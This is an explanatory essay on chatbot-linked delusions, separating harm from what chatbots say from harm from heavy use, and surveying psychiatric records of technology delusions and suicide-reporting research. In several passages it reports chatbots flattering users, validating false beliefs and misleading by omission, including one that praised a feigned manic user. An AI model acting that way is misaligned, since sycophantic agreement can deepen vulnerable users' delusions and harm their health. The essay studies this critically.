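# AI-Linked Delusions: Harm from What a Chatbot Says and Harm from the Medium

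## What does it mean to say that the content, or the medium, caused the harm?

AI-associated delusions are delusions that arise or grow during sustained use of an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT. Newspapers usually write of "AI psychosis" or "chatbot psychosis", although no diagnostic manual recognises either as a disorder. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) describes a typical course in which someone begins with harmless everyday use, and over time the chatbot affirms and amplifies a growing set of unusual beliefs. Some reported cases have ended in suicide or killing. Researchers disagree about how much the chatbots contributed, partly because they mean different things by "cause". One person may mean that the chatbot's messages persuaded the user of a false belief, while another may mean that long nights at a screen made the user ill.

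### The 2023 hypothesis and the reply

The question dates from August 2023, when the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* asking whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had no verified cases and, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, was relying on a gut feeling from trying ChatGPT himself. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) summarises his argument that the "cognitive dissonance" of talking to something that seems alive, but that the user knows is a machine, could trigger psychosis in predisposed people, especially if the chatbot also confirms far-fetched ideas. Østergaard made up examples of what patients might come to believe, for instance that a foreign intelligence agency was spying on them through the chatbot, or that they had devised a plan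 with ChatGPT to save the planet's climate.

From the start, the hypothesis was both that conversing with a humanlike machine causes the dissonance, whatever its replies contain, and that the replies provide the confirmation.

By August 2025 Østergaard was receiving emails from users, relatives and journalists about episodes much like the ones he had imagined. He told his university that he was "quite certain" of a causal relationship, but that his personal opinion was uninteresting until someone tested it. *Chatbot psychosis* (Kumari and Otermans, February 2026) said that the phenomenon was no longer just a hypothesis, but noted that nobody had yet done an epidemiological study of it.

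The reply was that people have always had delusions about new technology. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (Carlbring and Andersson, 2025) points out that patients in different decades have believed that the radio, the television or an online platform was sending them personal messages, and it treats chatbots as the latest example. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) takes the same view, borrowing the phrase "old wine in new bottles" from psychiatrists writing in 2003 about an earlier wave of technological excitement. The historical record partly supports this view, since descriptions of delusions about machines go back to 1810.

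But this reply does not fully answer Østergaard. The example of radios shows that a technology can feature in a delusion without causing it, but leaves open whether chatbots do something more. Carlbring and Andersson themselves think the interactivity of chatbots raises the risk by making it easier for a machine to collude with a delusion. "Books and films do not converse," they write. They mainly reject the idea of a new disorder, which Østergaard's hypothesis does not need.

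### Delusion, theme, cause and conviction

A delusion is a fixed belief that does not yield to contrary evidence. This is close to the wording of the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, though Nielsen and Osler warn that it is only a rough characterisation. Delusions are traditionally marked by certainty, impossible content and the failure of any attempt to correct them, but a real case can lack any of the three. Nor do these marks clearly distinguish delusions from religious belief, superstition or conspiracy thinking. The definition still helps distinguish a deluded person from someone who was only misinformed, such as a person who picks up a false claim from a chatbot but drops it on seeing the evidence.

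Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that may include delusions, hallucinations (perceiving things that are not there) and disorganised thought. Psychiatry has no settled definition of it. Nielsen and Osler find that the major manuals leave the noun undefined, while Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, read the latest edition of the DSM as requiring at least one of three core symptoms, which are delusions, hallucinations and disorganised speech. On either reading, psychosis is the wider category, and the chatbot cases mostly involve delusions without the other symptoms, which is one reason to prefer "AI-associated delusion" to the newspapers' label, "AI psychosis". Another reason is that "associated" leaves open whether the AI was the direct cause. Karthik Sarma, a resident in psychiatry at the University of California,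 San Francisco, says in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that "AI psychosis" implies the AI caused the psychosis directly, which may not be true.

The *theme* of a delusion is what it is about, such as a radio or a chatbot, regardless of what caused it. Psychiatrists often call this the delusion's content, which is easy to confuse with the content of a chatbot's messages. The term draws on a distinction made by the German psychiatrist Karl Jaspers, who separated the form of an experience, such as a memory or a hallucination, from its object. A person can imagine, remember or hallucinate the same white mouse. Similarly, the theme of a delusion is a poor guide to the illness. As Nielsen and Osler explain, patients with schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease may all be convinced that the neighbours are spying on them, but they may need different treatment.

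The theme of a delusion is a poor guide to its cause. Hudon and Stip mention a 47-year-old Canadian man who became convinced that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory after a chatbot repeatedly validated his ideas. His delusion was about mathematics, but the chatbot may still have helped cause it. Conversely, a woman whose psychosis began for other reasons might come to believe that a chatbot is watching her after exchanging a dozen dull messages with it. Her delusion would be about the chatbot, but the chatbot would probably have done little to cause it. When culture and surroundings shape the outward form of an illness rather than cause it, this is called *pathoplasticity*. The psychologist Paul Meehl used Jesuits to make the point. Nobody can have delusions about Jesuits without having heard of them, but it would be odd to conclude that hearing of them causes psychosis.

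Conviction, or how strongly a person holds a belief, can vary separately from the belief's theme and from what started it. A chatbot might turn an existing suspicion into a certainty without having started it or changed its theme. Any account based only on whether the chatbot started the belief will miss this effect.

Causation may also run the other way. Sarma has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not a cause, and heavy chatbot use might be a similar sign. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that a user's vulnerabilities and habits of use interact with features of the chatbot.

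Nielsen and Osler object to causal labels more broadly. They argue that talk of "AI-induced psychosis" is at worst like talk of "job loss psychosis", because causation in psychiatry is never that straightforward. Their objection holds if "cause" means sole cause. But it can still be true that a particular person would not have fallen ill when they did if they had kept their job, and a chatbot can be a cause in the same modest sense. This sense fits the stress-vulnerability model that Hudon and Stip apply to these cases, in which psychosis emerges when stress exceeds what a vulnerable person can adapt to.

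### How a chat assistant comes to agree with its user

A chat assistant is a large language model that people use through a chat window. The model has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. At each turn it takes in the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, and produces a new reply one fragment at a time. Prediction alone does not make a good assistant, so developers train the model further on people's reactions. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare candidate replies, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. Accuracy affects this training only through the raters' opinion of what is accurate. People also like agreement and praise, so a model trained on their ratings learns some *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user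 at the expense of accuracy. Østergaard and Nielsen and Osler both trace sycophancy to this kind of training. In April 2025, as *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* recounts, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that agreed with users even when their statements were deeply flawed.

### Content, medium and dose

Claims about causes are easier to test when they are framed as comparisons. The test is whether the beliefs change when one thing is altered and the rest stays the same.

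Suppose a man falls ill and believes that ChatGPT is broadcasting his thoughts. In 1950, he might have believed the same about the radio. If he would have been just as ill and just as certain with a radio instead of the chatbot, then the chatbot supplied the theme of his delusion and did no further harm.

A *content effect* is a change in belief caused by what the messages say. To test for one, researchers would keep the person, the app, the hours and the number of messages the same, but replace replies that endorse an odd idea with replies that question it. A *medium effect* is a change in belief or health caused by the channel or how a person uses it, whatever the messages say. To test for one, researchers would keep the words the same but change how they are delivered or how much of the day they take up.

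*Dose* means how long, how often and at what hours a person uses a medium, and harm from dose counts as harm from the medium. The clearest example in the literature is about anxiety, not delusion. A colleague of Sarma's has a patient who worries about her health and describes her aches to ChatGPT. It replies that this sounds normal and lists the symptoms that would call for a doctor. That is a good answer, but she asks the same question 20 times a day and gets the same reply. Sarma thinks the repetition may be making her anxiety worse, which a reader couldn't tell from any single reply.

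With delusions, the obvious worry about heavy use is lost sleep, which raises vulnerability to psychosis whatever kept the person awake. Joseph Pierre, a San Francisco psychiatrist quoted in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, says that trouble in people without earlier psychological problems typically follows "hours and hours on end" of use, during which they often go without company, sleep or even food. Hudon and Stip therefore want researchers to record hours of use per day and use at night, and to test whether the same amount of use has a greater effect on people who were already vulnerable.

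Østergaard made a similar distinction when he turned from delusions to mania, a state of abnormally raised mood and energy that can itself cause delusions. For delusions, Østergaard (2025), in *Chatbots and delusions*, blames the confirming of false beliefs. For mania, he proposes four other routes: the chatbot reinforces elated mood, keeps pace with racing thoughts, feeds hypersexuality and reduces the user's sleep. Sleep loss is an effect of the medium, while the reinforcement of elated mood comes mostly from what the replies say. Keeping pace is harder to classify because it depends on both instant availability and replies that follow every jump of thought. To try the idea out, he opened a free ChatGPT account and pretended to be at least mildly manic. The chatbot praised him, helped him write a message to a waitress he was supposedly flirting with, and wrote a pitch for a cryptocurrency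 tied to the movements of the planets. He acknowledges that this was one conversation and that he may have led the chatbot on. It is evidence of what ChatGPT would write at the time, but not of how such replies affect a patient.

Content and dose are also hard to separate in ordinary use, because flattering replies may keep people talking for longer. A comparison that holds hours of use fixed leaves out any harm that flattery does by lengthening sessions, while one that lets hours vary counts that harm as a content effect. Either choice is defensible, but they can give different estimates, so researchers have to state which they made.

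### A worked example with invented figures

A hypothetical experiment starts with 4,000 people who have begun to wonder whether the number plates they see in the street carry messages for them. Researchers randomly assign them to four groups of 1,000. One group reads a printed text that discusses the idea neutrally, and another reads one that endorses it. The other two discuss the idea with a chatbot, which stays neutral with one group and endorses the idea with the other. Everyone spends the same amount of time on it, at the same hours. Afterwards the researchers count how many people in each group hold the idea as a fixed false belief. No ethics committee would allow this experiment, and all the figures below are invented.

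| | Static text | Dialogue | Medium effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 3% | 1 point |
| Endorsing | 5% | 12% | 7 points |
| Content effect | 3 points | 9 points | Interaction: 6 points |

The content effect in each channel is the difference between the two figures in its column. Endorsement raises the share from 2% to 5% in static text, an effect of 3 percentage points, and from 3% to 12% in dialogue, an effect of 9 points. The medium effect for each kind of message is the difference between the two figures in its row, which is 1 point for neutral messages (3 − 2) and 7 points for endorsing ones (12 − 5).

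Endorsement has a larger effect in dialogue (9 points) than in print (3 points), and the difference of 6 points is the interaction. The medium effects also differ by 6 points (7 − 1). The total rise from the safest condition to the most dangerous is 12 − 2 = 10 points, made up of 3 from endorsement alone, 1 from dialogue alone and 6 that appear only when the two are combined.

The 10-point rise can't be divided between content and medium in a single way, because 6 of the points appear only when the two are combined. Starting from neutral text, if we change the message first and then the channel, content accounts for 3 points and the medium for 7. If we change the channel first, the medium accounts for 1 point and content for 9. Both divisions are correct, and they differ only in where they put the 6 shared points. For the same reason, neutral replies would take 9 points off the most dangerous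 condition, and moving the endorsement to paper would take off 7. These reductions add up to more than the whole rise because either step alone removes the shared 6.

Whether content and medium interact can depend on whether effects are compared as ratios or as differences. With these figures, endorsement multiplies the risk by 2.5 in print and by 4 in dialogue, so dialogue strengthens the effect of endorsement on a ratio scale as well. If the risk with endorsement in dialogue had been 7.5% instead of 12%, endorsement would have multiplied the risk by 2.5 in both channels, but it would still have added 3 percentage points in print and 4.5 in dialogue. Anyone who reports that a chatbot "amplifies" persuasion should specify which comparison they mean.

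Each explanation predicts a different pattern across the four groups. If chatbots only supply the themes of delusions, the share of people with delusions should be 2% in every group, though more of the delusions in the dialogue groups might be about chatbots. If only the content causes harm, the two endorsing groups should have equally high shares, and if only the medium does, the two dialogue groups should.

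This also shows why case reports tell us so little about what caused the harm. Nearly all of them come from one cell of the table, people who talked at length with a chatbot that endorsed their ideas. In the invented experiment, 120 people in that cell end up with a fixed false belief. If neither endorsement nor dialogue protects anyone, 20 of them would have developed it after reading a neutral text, but nobody could reliably identify those 20 from the case histories. The average may also hide large differences between users. A group share of 12% could arise if a tenth of users were vulnerable and three-quarters of those developed the belief, along with 5% of everyone else. Experiments on real people have only approximated this design.

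### Text that the exchange produces

The example assumes that a researcher can put the same message into either channel, which does not hold for chatbots. A book's author finishes the text before anyone opens it, so every reader gets the same words. A chatbot produces text only after the user types something, so each user gets a different text, depending on what they asked, how they put it and what the chatbot had already replied.

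*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) breaks this process into four paths of influence. The user's delusional messages can affect the chatbot's next messages and vice versa, and each party's earlier messages can affect its own later ones. In chat logs from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, a statistical model with influence in both directions fitted better than one in which the chatbot merely echoed the user. The largest accumulated influence ran from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones. This evidence is weaker than an experiment because it rests on which messages tend to follow which. The sample is also small and came largely from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. But it hardly takes statistics to see that, after hundreds of messages, what each party writes has grown partly out of what the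 other wrote earlier.

"Interactivity", the word Carlbring and Andersson use for what is new about chatbots, covers effects of both the medium and the content. Some of its effects are independent of the words. A fluent reply arriving within seconds can give the impression that somebody is there. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* contrasts the algorithms that choose social media posts, which lend themselves to beliefs about surveillance, with chatbots, whose responsiveness in ordinary language invites people to credit them with intentions. But interactivity also changes the words themselves, because it lets a chatbot take up a user's private idea, in the user's own vocabulary, and agree with it. A pamphlet can't do that, because its writer hasn't heard of the idea. Hamilton Morrin, whose group collected cases from the press, speaks of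 an "echo chamber for one" in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*.

Printing a conversation and giving it to someone else would not cleanly separate the effects of content and medium, even though the words would be the same. The chatbot fitted those words to the first person, so any difference in effect might come from the live exchange or from the poorer fit, and the printout alone is not enough to determine which. Kumari and Otermans list accessibility, persistence and personalised engagement as features that distinguish chatbots from older technology. Accessibility is largely a matter of how much people use the chatbot. Personalisation is a feature of the product that reaches the user as content.

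A model's *response pattern* is its tendency to answer in a certain way, which produces the content turn by turn and stays reasonably constant from one conversation to the next. Sycophancy is one response pattern, and a tendency to ask for evidence would be another. A response pattern differs from a message because the same pattern produces different words for every user. It differs from the medium because two models with identical chat windows can answer quite differently. Researchers can test its effect by changing the model's tendency while keeping the chat window, the users and their hours of use the same. OpenAI's April 2025 update was roughly a change of this sort, though OpenAI did not run it as an experiment on delusions. In the invented table, "endorsing" describes a particular text in the print column and a response pattern in the dialogue column, so the 9-point content effect in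 the dialogue column is the effect of a tendency to endorse.

The category also includes harm that a check of individual messages would miss. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who updates beliefs by the rules of probability while talking to a sycophantic chatbot. The user could still spiral into confidence in an outlandish belief, even when the chatbot was prevented from making false claims or when the user was told that it might be sycophantic. Suppose a man thinks he can predict share prices, and 8 of his 20 forecasts have been right. A chatbot that mentions only those 8 could mislead him by omission without saying anything false. The simulation shows that delusional spiraling can happen to an ideal reasoner, but it does not estimate how often it happens to people.

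Some cases will still be hard to classify. Sarma attributes the anxious patient's trouble partly to the absence of a person who would notice that she has asked the same question all day. If we take the chatbot's way of answering as given, the problem is her dose. But if a model could detect the twentieth request and answer it differently from the first, the same harm would count as the result of a response pattern.

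## What does the psychiatric record show about delusions involving technology?

If chatbots only supply the themes of delusions, earlier machines should have done the same. Doctors have recorded patients' beliefs about machines for more than two hundred years, so there is plenty of material to check. Most of it is single cases and small samples of hospital files, and it contains much more information about the themes of delusions than about why the patients fell ill.

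### From the air loom to household electricity

In 1810 John Haslam, the apothecary at London's Bethlem Hospital, published a book about a patient named James Tilly Matthews. Matthews believed that his persecutors were controlling him with an "air loom", a machine that acted on him through magnetically charged gases. Looms, magnetism and the chemistry of gases were all topical in Britain at the time. Doctors disagreed about the case, and Haslam's subtitle refers to a "remarkable difference in medical opinion". The 2026 review by Syed Ali Bokhari and colleagues, *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, describes the book as one of the earliest detailed accounts of a delusion about technology.

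Later patients had delusions about newer inventions. The Psychologist, a British magazine, quotes asylum notes from 1889 on Henry Staples, 59, who thought that telegraph wires above his head were carrying messages about his character. Another patient complained that wires followed her down the street and pulled her bonnet off. Once electricity reached private houses, patients began to describe wires in their homes. In 1908 Louisa Betsy Fleming believed that wires around her home were charging it with electricity. She left Lancaster Moor Asylum after a few months.

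In 1919, the Viennese psychoanalyst Victor Tausk described patients who blamed what he called an "influencing machine" for their thoughts, movements and bodily sensations. The machines drew on the most advanced technology of the time, but patients could never fully explain them. Tausk thought the machine was a projection of the patient's own body. In the essay *Psycho Machine*, the psychiatrist Thomas Fuchs traces the technologies in these delusions from electromagnetism and telegraphy through film, radio and lasers to computers and the internet.

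Doctors tend to publish cases that strike them as unusual, so a string of cases like this can't show how common such delusions were or whether they became more common. To find that out, researchers have to sample a hospital's files without regard to how interesting the cases are.

### Hospital files from Ljubljana and Pennsylvania

In *Psychopathology of Schizophrenia in Ljubljana (Slovenia) From 1881 To 2000*, Škodlar, Dernovšek and Kocmur (2008) compared how often different delusional themes appeared over time in the files of 120 patients admitted to the city's psychiatric hospital with schizophrenia for the first time. They chose the files at random, ten from each decade. Delusions of outside influence and control and delusions with technical themes both became more common after radio spread in the 1920s and television in the 1950s. They call the increase "obvious" and the rise in delusions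 of control after television "dramatic", the latter in a passage quoted in Mind Hacks' *In the age of paranoia, my MTV wants me* (2008).

With ten patients per decade, each patient accounts for ten percentage points. A rise from one patient to four between neighbouring decades could easily be chance, so only comparisons that pool several decades provide much evidence. According to Time's *The Psychopathology of Schizophrenia*, the researchers acknowledge the small sample, their reliance on other people's notes, and a century of change in what doctors knew about schizophrenia.

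The last of these problems especially affects the television result. The German psychiatrist Kurt Schneider listed "first-rank symptoms" that he considered characteristic of schizophrenia, including the feeling that an outside force controls one's body or mind. Škodlar and colleagues found a striking increase in first-rank symptoms after his ideas spread in the 1950s, the decade in which television arrived. Some of the "dramatic" rise in delusions of control may therefore have occurred because psychiatrists had learned to ask about them. This concern applies less to the radio result, which came earlier, or to technical themes, since Schneider's symptoms don't have to involve a machine.

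Religious and magical delusions were least common between 1941 and 1980, when a communist government discouraged religion for most of the period, and became more common between 1981 and 2000. The evidence from religious themes is more persuasive in one respect, because steadily improving notes would not produce a fall followed by a rise. But doctors under a communist government may also have been less inclined to write down religious talk.

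The American evidence is weaker than often assumed. In *Delusion content across the 20th century in an American psychiatric hospital*, Cannon and Kramer (2012) sampled the files of 102 patients discharged from a Pennsylvania state hospital between 1913 and 1999. They compared the 51 discharged before 1950 with the 51 discharged later. Only two themes changed significantly, both becoming more common. The test statistics they report correspond to a rise from 7 patients to 17 for general beliefs about persecution, and from 2 to 10 for the belief that someone was spying on them.

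Bokhari and colleagues cite this study as showing that delusions about radio, television, telephones and radar increased over the century. Cannon and Kramer do mention technology among the themes of recent years, along with syphilis in the early 1900s, Germans in the Second World War and Communists in the Cold War, but they describe these themes without testing for trends. They link the rise in beliefs about spying to both surveillance technology and the Cold War, and the two influences can't be separated using the files. They also had complete data for only 15 patients from before 1940, and thin notes could make early delusions look less varied than they were. The dates are also imprecise because patients in the earlier group had stayed for twelve and a half years on average, so someone discharged in 1948 may well have fallen ill in the 1930s.

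### The internet and *The Truman Show*

In 1997, Tan and colleagues in Canada published the first case of an internet delusion, in a man who believed that a neighbour was putting his personal information online and that the internet controlled his life. *Internet-related Delusional Disorder* (Kuo and Hwu, 2007) collected the 16 cases published by 2005. The patients were nine men and seven women aged 19 to 64, and nearly all felt persecuted. One thought that Bill Gates was spying on him and destroying his files. Another believed that his sister-in-law was using the internet to read his thoughts and send him voices.

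Most of the psychiatrists who reported these cases saw them as familiar illnesses. In *Internet delusions* (2006), Lerner, Libov and Witztum described two people with no psychiatric history whose first psychosis involved the internet, and concluded that their delusions were modified forms of known ones, not a new diagnosis. Catalano, Catalano and colleagues had gone slightly further in *Delusions About the Internet* (1999), where they suggested that the delusions of two men who felt controlled by the internet might be a new subtype.

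Vaughan Bell and colleagues published four cases in 2005 and argued that the internet could affect how a delusion arises as well as what it is about. Mind Hacks' *internet delusions* (2005), a post from Bell's own research group, recounts the case of a woman who had begun to have paranoid thoughts and looked up an ingredient on a packet of chewing gum. Her searches convinced her that she had uncovered a secret terrorist network and that the authorities were watching her with phone taps and hidden cameras. The post adds that a different search engine would presumably have led her to a different delusion. Her suspicion came before the search, so the pages did not start her illness. But she built the delusion from what she read there, so the pages contributed more to it than a radio does when a patient believes it is talking about him.

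Kuo and Hwu's own patient is harder to interpret. She was an 18-year-old student in Taiwan who had exchanged emails for three years with a French boyfriend she had never met. She said a mutual friend, also known to her only online, had written to tell her that the boyfriend had killed himself because of her, and then that his parents and two of his grandparents had done the same. She was sure all five deaths were her fault, and nobody could persuade her otherwise. She recovered after four weeks of medication and psychotherapy, but the psychiatrists never established whether the boyfriend or the messages had existed. If someone did send the messages, the story came from a hoax, and her illness lay in how she reacted to it.

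The best-known theme of the period came from *The Truman Show* (1998), a film in which a man discovers that his whole life is a television programme and everyone around him is an actor. In 2012, Joel and Ian Gold reported five patients who believed something similar about themselves and referred to the film by name. The delusions mixed persecution, grandiosity and self-reference (the belief that unrelated events are about oneself), all of which psychiatrists already knew, and the Golds concluded that culture had shaped them. They proposed that people have a "Suspicion System" for detecting threats from others, and that it goes wrong in psychosis. On this account, the film supplied the details of what the patients suspected. This is plausible, but five cases can't show whether the patients would have been well without the film.

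### Technology delusions in Los Angeles, 2016 to 2024

The largest modern study, *The algorithm is hacked* (Burns, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), draws on the notes of all 228 adults who enrolled in a day programme for psychotic disorders at the University of California, Los Angeles, between December 2016 and May 2024. Most had schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder, and 94.3% had already spent time in a psychiatric hospital. The researchers extracted every description of a delusion, classified it by traditional type, and separately marked any mention of new technology. Two of them independently coded a tenth of the sample to check the coding.

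Of the 201 patients whose notes recorded delusions, 104 (51.7%) had delusions involving new technology. The most common belief, held by 40 patients, was that someone had hacked their phone, computer or Wi-Fi. About a quarter of the 104 had delusions involving social media, most often Instagram. Another 21 believed there were hidden cameras, microphones or other devices, and 11 had some version of the Truman Show delusion. One patient found special messages in his Spotify playlists, and another became suspicious when his router reset itself twice. The study had no separate category for chatbots.

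In a logistic regression with year of admission as the only predictor, the odds of having a technology delusion rose by about 15% a year (odds ratio 1.15, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.31). Odds are the number of patients with such delusions divided by the number without, so the share of patients with them rises more slowly than the odds. If half of the patients had technology delusions one year, a 15% rise in the odds would take the share to about 53.5% the next. Over eight years the odds would roughly triple, which would take a share of 35% to about 62%. But the confidence interval is wide. Over eight years, its lower end implies a rise in the odds of less than 10%, and its upper end implies a nearly ninefold rise.

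The trend may partly reflect staff becoming more aware of technology delusions and asking about them more often, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge. The paper's counts are also inconsistent. Its demographic table lists 77 patients with technology delusions and 154 without, a total of 231 in a sample of 228, while the text reports 104 with technology delusions. The paper does not explain the difference, so it is unclear which count went into the regression. I would still be surprised if technology themes had not increased as phones became such a large part of daily life, but the 15% is a rough estimate.

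What counts as a delusion rather than a reasonable worry also changes. Some patients feared that their apps were accessing other parts of their phones, which apps sometimes do. Burns and colleagues counted fears like this as delusional only because of their context, the distress they caused and how much patients took them to be about themselves. Bell (2006) raises a related problem with the DSM's rule that a belief is not a delusion if it is ordinary in the person's culture or subculture. The internet lets people with a rare belief find each other and form a subculture around it.

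### Delusions about an internet the patient had never used

Most psychiatrists attribute all this to pathoplasticity. Kuo and Hwu summarise a strict version of this explanation from Thomas Stompe and colleagues, who divide the formation of a delusion into stages. They think technology matters only at the last stage, when a vague conviction of being watched or controlled acquires concrete details.

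The best evidence for this comes from patients who had delusions about a technology they did not use. Compton's *Internet Delusions* (2003) described three psychotic inpatients, two of whom were completely unfamiliar with computers and the internet. Their beliefs were typical of the period. One patient thought that the internet was controlling her through implanted microchips and household appliances, one that people were distributing her photographs online, and one that "www" people were following her. Internet use can't have made the two unfamiliar patients ill, and they must have picked up the idea from conversation, newspapers or television. Clinicians have since seen AI-themed delusions in patients with no recorded chatbot use.

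Such cases don't prove that using a technology is harmless, just as a teetotaller's delusion about whisky wouldn't show whether drinking can cause psychosis.

Other findings also suggest, though weakly, that heavy use does not explain why some delusions involve technology. Burns and colleagues expected technology delusions to be more common in younger patients, but patients with such delusions averaged 28.6 years old and those without averaged 29.6, a difference well within chance. In *Ever-present threats from information technology*, Mason, Stevenson and Freedman (2014) surveyed 181 people outside psychiatric care about their fears of technology. Among the 131 who did not work in information technology, "cyber-paranoia" was higher in people who used the internet less often (a correlation of −0.35) and in those who knew less about technology (−0.34). However, older people in this group scored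 higher and used the internet much less, so age could explain part of the pattern. Some of the questions also measure ordinary worry, such as whether computers are changing children's brains for the worse.

### Is technology more than a new vocabulary?

Pathoplasticity leaves a puzzle about why patients choose machines so often. People also spend their days with furniture and shoes, which rarely persecute anyone. Hirjak and Fuchs (2010), in *Delusions of technical alien control*, studied three patients who felt that machines controlled their thoughts, movements and feelings, and argued that modern technology is especially well suited to what people experience in schizophrenia. They point to four properties:

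- Its workings are hidden, so a user sees the effect but not the cause.
- It acts across distance, so a persecutor does not have to be in the room.
- It easily produces sights and sounds with no visible source.
- It turns mental processes into things. A recording, for example, turns speech into an object that someone else can store and play back, and from there it is a short step to thinking of one's own thoughts as signals that others can intercept.

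A person whose thoughts no longer feel like their own might find all of this a convincing explanation. In *The Technical Delusion*, Sconce traces how the histories of electronics, power and insanity depend on one another, and likewise rejects the view that delusions of electronic control merely reflect modern life.

Spirits have most of these properties too. A demon is invisible, acts from afar and speaks without a body, and people blamed demons long before radio existed. Only the fourth property seems specific to machines. A delusion can also involve a political persecutor who uses technology. In *From collective memory to clinical cases*, Başaran, Gazey and colleagues (2025) studied the files of 122 Turkish inpatients with political delusions. The most common theme was an intrusive state, which some patients believed was controlling their minds through implanted chips. A researcher could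 classify these patients' delusions as either political or technological.

Hirjak and Fuchs could still be right that some technologies fit psychosis better than others. If so, radios and phones should appear in delusions more often than equally familiar machines that lack the four properties, such as bicycles. Burns and colleagues counted only new technologies, so their figures don't allow this comparison. Even a very good fit would explain only why ill people's delusions involve machines. Showing that technology makes people ill, or makes their delusions firmer, would take separate evidence.

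### What would count against pathoplasticity?

Bokhari and colleagues reviewed 43 sources and organised them around pathoplasticity, but they concede that the idea is open to a charge of circularity. It is hard to refute because delusions about a new device confirm that themes follow technology, while the absence of such delusions can always be explained by saying that the device is not yet important enough in the culture.

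A Korean study by Oh, Kim and Park (2012), *Nature of Persecutors and Their Behaviors in the Delusions of Schizophrenia*, compared inpatient records from 1996–2000 with records from 2006–2010 and found no overall change in who the persecutors were or what they did. They suggested that ten years might be too short an interval to show a change. Burns and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as showing a fall in political persecutors as South Korea became more democratic. The null result has had little effect on the theory.

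Bokhari and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which researchers would register in advance which themes they expect to appear and disappear with which technologies. Nobody has done this yet. For chatbots, researchers might predict that beliefs about being watched through a chatbot will exceed a stated share of new patients' delusions by a stated year, and that beliefs about some declining technology will fall below a stated share. Coders who did not know the admission dates could then classify the delusions. Predicting disappearances would help because it is easier to fit new themes to a vague theory than to use it to predict which old ones will disappear.

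People usually use "pathoplasticity" to mean both that the themes of delusions follow the surroundings and that the surroundings did not cause the illness. Passing this test would support only the first claim. The hospital files support that claim reasonably well, whatever the exact size of the changes. The second is mostly an assumption, because these studies all include only people who were already ill.

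The share of patients whose delusions involve a technology doesn't show whether that technology makes more people ill. Suppose a town has 20 first admissions for psychosis a year before radio arrives. If radio changes only what delusions are about, the town might still have 20 admissions, 10 of them with delusions about radio. If radio also makes more people ill, it might have 30 admissions, 15 of them with delusions about radio. The share is 50% in both cases. A researcher who pulls ten files at random, as Škodlar and colleagues did for each decade, would expect to find about five radio delusions either way and could not detect the ten extra patients. Case reports, such as those by Nitzan and colleagues of people who fell ill after online relationships, can't answer the question either, because they don't count the people who had such relationships and stayed well. To find out whether a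 technology raises the number of people who become ill, researchers would have to compare rates of new illness between people with more and less exposure to it.

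## Did print, radio, television and social media cause harm, or only supply themes?

Researchers have compared the effects of more and less exposure to several older media, but hardly ever with delusions as the outcome. Most of this research is about news coverage of suicide, the best-documented case of a mass medium's words doing serious harm. Studying it raises the same problem of separating the effect of what the reports said from that of how many there were.

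### News reports of suicide

The hero of Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774) kills himself, and the book reportedly led to a spike in suicides among young men across Europe. Researchers therefore call a rise in suicides after media coverage of a suicide the Werther effect. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies that counted deaths before and after news reports. After the media reported a celebrity's suicide, suicides in the general population rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%), typically over the next four weeks. When the reports gave the method, suicides by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%).

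The 13% rise in total suicides is the evidence that coverage caused deaths, since the 30% rise in deaths by the reported method could have come from people switching methods. Suppose that 100 people in a country would have died by suicide in a given month, 20 of them by the method in the news. If the coverage affected only the choice of method, 6 of the other 80 might switch to that one. Deaths by that method would rise by 30%, but the total would still be 100. The coverage would then have changed how people died without causing any deaths, much as radio can supply the theme of a delusion without making anyone ill. The studies followed the figures for two months at most, so some of the additional deaths may only have happened a few weeks earlier than they otherwise would have.

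It is harder to tell whether the harm comes from what the reports say or from how many there are, because a celebrity's death also produces far more coverage. For suicide reporting in general, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found no clear effect, with a ratio of 1.002 for each additional article (0.997 to 1.008), usually measured over a single day. If that ratio were real and compounded, 61 extra articles would raise suicides by 13%. The estimate is too uncertain to support that calculation, but it shows that the findings on celebrity deaths and on suicide reporting in general may not conflict. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which further suicides were more likely after prominent and extensive coverage, which would be an effect of the amount of coverage.

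In *Is the narrative the message?*, Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2022) classified 6,367 articles from newspapers and news sites read in Toronto between 2011 and 2014. They considered 2,882 potentially harmful because they reported a celebrity's suicide, or someone else's suicide along with the method. Another 355 were potentially protective because they offered, for example, a message of hope or advice on getting help, and did not mention any suicide or attempt. Suicides in Toronto rose or levelled off in the four weeks after the potentially harmful articles, fell after the potentially protective ones, and barely changed after the rest.

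A content effect would produce this pattern. But about 30 of these articles appeared every week, and the researchers treated each one as a separate event, so they counted the same deaths many times. They had only about 208 weeks of deaths to explain, so the evidence is weaker than the number of articles suggests.

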